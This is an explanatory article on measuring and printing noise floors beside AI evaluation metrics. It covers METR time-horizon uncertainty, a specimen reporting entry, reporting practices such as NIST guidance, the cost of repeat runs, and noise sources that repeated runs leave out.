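The result also depends on which random labels the tester adds. Ushio and colleagues compared two estimators of the balanced error that are both unbiased when the label probabilities are exact, so the one with less variance should be better. When half the added labels were positive, the estimator with the smaller bootstrap variance scored better on only one of six real datasets. Averaging over nine proportions raised this to five of six. They see this agreement as support for averaging, but it would be stronger evidence if they had chosen to average before seeing the results.

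Other relations come from the subject matter. Using recordings from mice and people, Thobani and colleagues checked whether their methods matched the same brain area across individuals while keeping different areas distinct. A capability score should never fall when performance improves.

A widely used measure of AI progress can violate this requirement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, the task length, measured in the time a person would need, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. A METR note from March 2026 describes an experiment that changed the results of Claude Opus 4.6, the top scorer at the time, so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. METR fits an S-shaped curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths, and this curve predicts almost certain success on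 very short tasks. A few failures there make the fitted curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing them makes the curve steeper and shortens the time horizon.

### Uncertainty outside the floor

METR publishes a confidence interval with each time horizon, and the interval often extends by a factor of two in both directions. It calculates the interval by resampling groups of related tasks, then tasks, then attempts. The interval therefore reflects uncertainty about which tasks are in the test. But every resample uses the same type of curve and the same task lengths, so the interval cannot reflect errors in either. A repeat floor would not reflect these errors either, because running the model again does not change the type of curve or the task lengths.

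| Source of uncertainty | In the interval? | Effect on recent time horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks the test includes | Yes | Often a factor of two either way |
| Type of curve | No | Up to 35% lower |
| Errors in task lengths | No | Perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |

Task lengths come from timing people or, where no one has completed the task, from a researcher's estimate. METR's author calculates that 80% of individual timings are within about a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded lengths are more likely to be overestimates, which makes the best models' time horizons too long. To estimate this effect, the author added more error to the lengths and extrapolated back to zero error. Roughly doubling the error variance increased Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon by between 0% and 150%, so the size of the correction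 is very uncertain.

According to the note, reasonable alternatives generally stay within the published intervals. This is reassuring about the published values, but it does not mean the intervals allow for these errors. Suppose a time horizon of 12 hours has an interval from 6 to 24 hours. If errors in task lengths have raised the estimate, and correcting them lowers the estimate and both ends of the interval by 30%, the interval becomes 4.2 to 16.8 hours. A true value of 5 hours would be outside the original interval but inside the corrected one. Most of the alternatives also lower the estimate, so their effects would tend to add up instead of cancelling.

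Simulations could show how wrong one type of curve would be if another were correct, but not which type describes real models. A further test, meant to settle this, compared the curves' predictions on groups of tasks left out of the fit. A curve with the same slope for every model did best, but several quite different curves came close.

Resampling does not fully account for the choice of tasks either. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public lowered Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon by 40%, mainly because of a few AI research tasks on which it did unusually well. Resampling can reflect this sensitivity, because some resamples will contain fewer of those tasks. But the test has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so resampling cannot show how a model would perform on longer work.

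## What to print beside a metric value

A *printed floor* is a noise floor that an evaluator measures under the same settings as a metric value and reports beside it. Readers need it because they can rarely work it out themselves. The floor for calibration error depends on the number of answers and bins. The floor for CKA depends on the effective dimension of both networks, which readers cannot calculate without the networks' activations. The floor can also change between software versions. Huang's benchmark of tool documentation grew from 320 tasks to 344, and later runs cover each task twice instead of three times. A floor from the earlier release would be wrong for the later one, and Huang never compares runs across the two.

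In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results and checked whether they included the settings needed to repeat each test. For most benchmarks, they checked only for the temperature and the maximum answer length. At least one required setting was missing for 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Even a complete entry could omit the random seed and the hardware, which can affect the repeat floor. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an independent evaluator had published scores. The independent evaluators reported 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers reported none.

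The original papers may include some of these details, since the collection draws partly on leaderboards. But people often quote a value without its context. Reuel and colleagues trace the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, to a version with 500 questions instead of the full 5,000. A reader who assumed the full version would calculate an error bar about a third of the right size. A second source seldom helps, because 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party.

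### A specimen entry

An entry for an imaginary test with four options per question could read:

> Accuracy is 70%, with a 95% interval of 65–75% for new questions of the same kind. This is the average of five runs on 200 questions, using test version 2.1 at temperature 0.8. The null floor, from simulated guessing, is 25% with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The repeat floor is 2.3 points, which is the standard deviation of single runs, estimated from five runs on one server with one prompt. The ceiling is 95% because the answer key is wrong on ten questions. In a recovery test on simulated models with true accuracies of 25%, 50%, 70% and 90%, bias was under 0.1 points and interval coverage was 94%.

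The interval has to be labeled with the quantity it estimates. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., NIST, 2026) calls accuracy on the test's own questions *benchmark accuracy* and accuracy on all similar questions *generalized accuracy*. In the specimen, the interval for benchmark accuracy would be only 68–72%, because the choice of questions would no longer add error. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population of questions, as NIST's *New Report* points out in its summary of the work.

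The evaluator has to compute the null floor the same way as the metric value. The standard deviation of a guesser's score is 3.1 points for one run but 1.4 for the average of five. The entry also includes the method used to obtain the floor, because random numbers and shuffled data can give very different floors, as they did for the brain recordings.

A reader can use the number of repeats to calculate the minimum reliable difference. With five runs of each model on the same questions, this difference is 1.76 × 2.3, or about 4 points. The evaluator can also print it, as *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* does for each metric.

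With a ceiling of 95%, the model has covered (70 − 25) / (95 − 25) = 64% of the available range. It helps to check that the ceiling is reachable. Huang's ceiling is the smallest number of tool calls that solves each task, and an automatic check tests whether an agent with well-written documentation can achieve it. The check fails consistently for only one of the 20 tools. Huang also names four tools that a stronger model uses well even with the defective documentation. Those tools leave almost no room for improvement, so including them in an average makes every repair method look less effective.

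The list of synthetic systems shows where the metric has worked. Without it, a reader can't tell whether someone tested a calibration metric only on perfectly calibrated models or only on smooth errors. If a table has room for only one floor, a repeat floor is more useful for comparing models, and a null floor is more useful for claiming that a property is present, and the rest can go in the caption.

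### Two examples of printed floors

Entrants in the WhestBench contest write programs that estimate the average output of each neuron in a network over random inputs, using limited computation. A program's error is the mean squared difference between its estimates and reference values. The organisers compute the reference values by averaging over a billion random inputs, so these values also have a small error. WhestBench's *How Ground Truth Is Generated* gives the resulting noise floor as the variance of a neuron's output divided by the number of inputs. With a variance of 0.18 and a billion inputs, even a perfect entry would have an error of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

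A strong entry has an error of about 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, some 200,000 times the floor, so entrants can ignore the floor in official results. The quick setting for tests on an entrant's own computer uses only 2.56 million inputs, which raises the floor to about 7 × 10⁻⁸, still about 500 times smaller than the strong entry's error. But if a much better program had a local error of 10⁻⁷, most of that error would come from the reference. Because the reference's error is independent of the program's, the entrant could subtract the floor and estimate the program's own error at 3 × 10⁻⁸. The organisers also warn that local scores change with the random seed, but they don't say by how much, so an entrant comparing two versions of a program should use the same seeds for both.

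The second example is harder to interpret. In *Conditioning noise is a free regularizer for LoRA fine-tuning*, Moutselos and Maglogiannis (2026) trained detectors for flaws such as blur and air bubbles in microscope images of tissue. Their metric, F1, combines the share of flawed areas a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. On 281 images, two versions of their training method beat the baseline by 0.0073 (95% interval 0.0042 to 0.0110) and 0.0129 (97.5% interval 0.0068 to 0.0201). Retraining the baseline with different seeds gave F1 scores with a standard deviation of 0.0112.

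Both intervals exclude zero, but they come from resampling the images while keeping the trained detectors fixed. They are good evidence that these detectors beat that baseline, but not that the method would win again with new seeds. If seeds mattered as much on the 281 images, the difference between two single training runs would have a standard deviation of 0.0158, larger than either gain. Both comparisons also use the same baseline, so a baseline that scored low by chance would inflate both gains.

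The seed spread may be smaller on the 281 images, because Moutselos and Maglogiannis measured it on only 24 images, with three trainings. All twelve detectors trained with some version of the method separated flawed from clean patches better than the baseline did, by two to four times the seed spread for that measure. A reader can reasonably conclude that the method improves this separation, but not that retraining would reliably raise F1 by 0.01. Settling the F1 question would require training each kind of detector several times and testing every run on the 281 images.

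Moutselos and Maglogiannis also found that choosing a detector's alarm threshold on the same images used to test it raised F1 by 0.016, more than either gain. Many papers ignore this bias. Moutselos and Maglogiannis avoided it by choosing the threshold without the test images' labels, and they report its size so that readers can judge results obtained without this precaution.

### What evaluators report now

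*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced or studied benchmarks, published at major academic venues from 2018 to 2024, and found that few used statistical tests. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, though some of the reported differences may still be real. The review may have missed benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and practice may have improved since 2024.

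The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports on a study by the research group Epoch AI of how much undisclosed settings can change a score. One model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, depending on the configuration. The standard software packages for running this test use different prompts, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. Some of the 6-point difference in scores may be noise. If each score came from a single run, and prediction noise made up half the variance, four runs of one configuration would typically spread over about 4 points.

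Other differences are much too large for that explanation. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the software that runs the agent moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The company serving a model mattered even more. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA-Diamond through some providers and below 40% through others, because of problems such as cut-off answers and settings that were passed incorrectly. An evaluator should therefore print the provider and the agent software along with the noise floor.

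NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes a draft of voluntary practices, published in January 2026, that includes a section on analysing and reporting results. According to Executive Gov, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and advises against treating scores as absolute measures. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST to make reliability an evaluation objective in its own right. The repeat floor would then also serve as a measure of reliability, because an agent that succeeds on one run and fails on the next is less useful to the people who rely on it.

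NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, followed in July with guidance for outside evaluators. Its *Best Practice* (2026) recommends choosing the number of questions and repeats by weighing statistical power against cost. It also recommends checking automatic graders for bias and comparing them with human judgements on a representative sample, which resembles a recovery test. But it excludes the interpretation of results, where a reader would need the noise floor.

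In a checklist reproduced in *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), academic authors are similarly asked to state which sources of variation their error bars include, how they calculated the error bars, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. The answers would supply much of the information needed for a repeat floor, but not a null floor, because error bars do not reveal bias.

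### The cost of measuring floors

Null floors often cost little, because an evaluator can simulate guesses or shuffle existing data without running the model again. Repeat floors can be expensive, especially for agents. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways to make coding agents cheaper, using four agent setups and two benchmarks. Including the unmodified baselines, there were 32 combinations, and running each one three times would have taken 96 runs and cost about $7,500.

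They instead ran all eight baselines and nine of the 24 modified combinations three times each, and the other 15 combinations once, for a total of 66 runs. Their published costs per task imply a total of roughly $4,500, compared with about $2,500 for running everything once. The standard deviation of the baselines' success rates ranged from 0.87 to 4.00 points, so a single floor for all setups would have been misleading.

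For each combination they ran only once, Hu and colleagues used the floor of the matching baseline. This assumes that the modifications do not make results noisier. Eight of the nine repeated combinations showed no clear sign of extra noise. Hu and colleagues used the larger floor for the ninth, where costs varied 2.39 times as much as in the baseline.

The weak point is the small number of repeats. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a standard deviation from three runs is uncertain by about 52%, but they still call a single-run effect robust if it exceeds 1.90 times that standard deviation. That threshold would be right only if they knew the true standard deviation. With three baseline runs, an agent whose performance had not changed would cross the threshold in either direction about 24% of the time, instead of the intended 10%. This hardly affects their largest cost reduction, 42%, because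 the thresholds for cost ranged from about 5% to 16%, but effects close to the threshold are much less certain.

Pooling repeats across systems improves the estimate of a metric's noise without requiring more runs. *DecoyCount* (2026), a study of how models count objects in images, has three repeats for each of 18 combinations of model and test condition. Pooling their variances gives a standard deviation of 0.70 points, with an uncertainty of about 12%. Two single runs must therefore differ by at least 1.93 points for the difference to be distinguished from noise, and *DecoyCount* compares every result with this threshold. Pooling works best when the systems are about equally noisy, which was only partly true here. The threshold ranged from 1.57 to 2.22 points across conditions, and Kimi-k3 was the noisiest model in all of them, so the pooled threshold is probably too low for that model.

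### Dismissing real effects

An evaluator who treats every difference below the floor as zero will discard real effects. *DecoyCount* describes such differences as "flat", but a measured difference of 1.5 points between two models has a 95% interval of about −0.4 to 3.4 points, so the true improvement could be sizeable. A developer who rejects ten independent changes worth half a point each, because none exceeds the floor, could miss out on five points in total.

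Grynets and colleagues report an effect only when the difference exceeds the spread of repeated runs. In their simulation, with five runs of each system, the true difference has to be about 5.8 standard deviations for this rule to detect it 80% of the time. An ordinary t-test on the same runs needs about 2.0. The rule also becomes less sensitive as runs are added, because the range between the highest and lowest results tends to grow. They acknowledge that the rule is deliberately conservative, but this loss of sensitivity with more data is hard to justify.

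They also give an example in which a judge's scores for identical material differed by 0.081. They conclude that an earlier gap of 0.315, measured on six cases, was noise. That gap is nearly four times the 0.081 noise floor, so the floor alone does not support this conclusion. Six cases may well have been too few to show a real difference, but confirming that requires measuring the floor on six cases.

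Readers who see only a test's verdict can miss harm as well as improvement. In *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (2026), AI agents rewrote low-level programs for a new chip, and a test compared each new version with the current best. In practice, the test had no "slower" verdict. It called 110 of 174 comparisons flat, including 19 in which the new version was slower by at least 1.64 standard errors. Chance would produce about 9 to 14 such cases. In four of the 19, the new version was slower by more than eight standard errors, which chance cannot plausibly explain.

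Reports should print the difference and its interval beside the noise floor, not replace them with a verdict. Readers can then apply a strict threshold when a false alarm would be harmful and a looser one when they are looking for ideas to test further.

### Noise that the floor leaves out

A small printed floor can also give false assurance, because it covers only the sources of noise that the evaluator varied. *How to benchmark* (2026) describes two program implementations that should have been equally fast but differed by perhaps 10%, and repeating the test did not remove the gap. The cause was code alignment, the way the program's instructions lined up in memory, which stayed the same on every run. The researchers confirmed this by building 16 copies of the program with irrelevant constants that shifted its position.

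In AI evaluation, the prompt, the provider and the agent software often stay fixed in the same way. In the study by Chen and colleagues, one small model's average scores had a standard deviation of 0.8 points across four wordings of the prompt, but only 0.2 points across reruns with a single wording. *DecoyCount* states that its noise floor covers variation between repeated samples but not differences in implementation. The words "five runs, one server, one prompt" in the specimen entry likewise show the limits of its floor.

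A noise floor that omits some sources of noise is still useful as a lower limit on the total. If a difference is too small to distinguish from the noise between reruns, independent variation from prompts and providers can only make it less certain. When the difference is distinguishable, readers can see from the label which sources of noise the evaluator has not yet varied.
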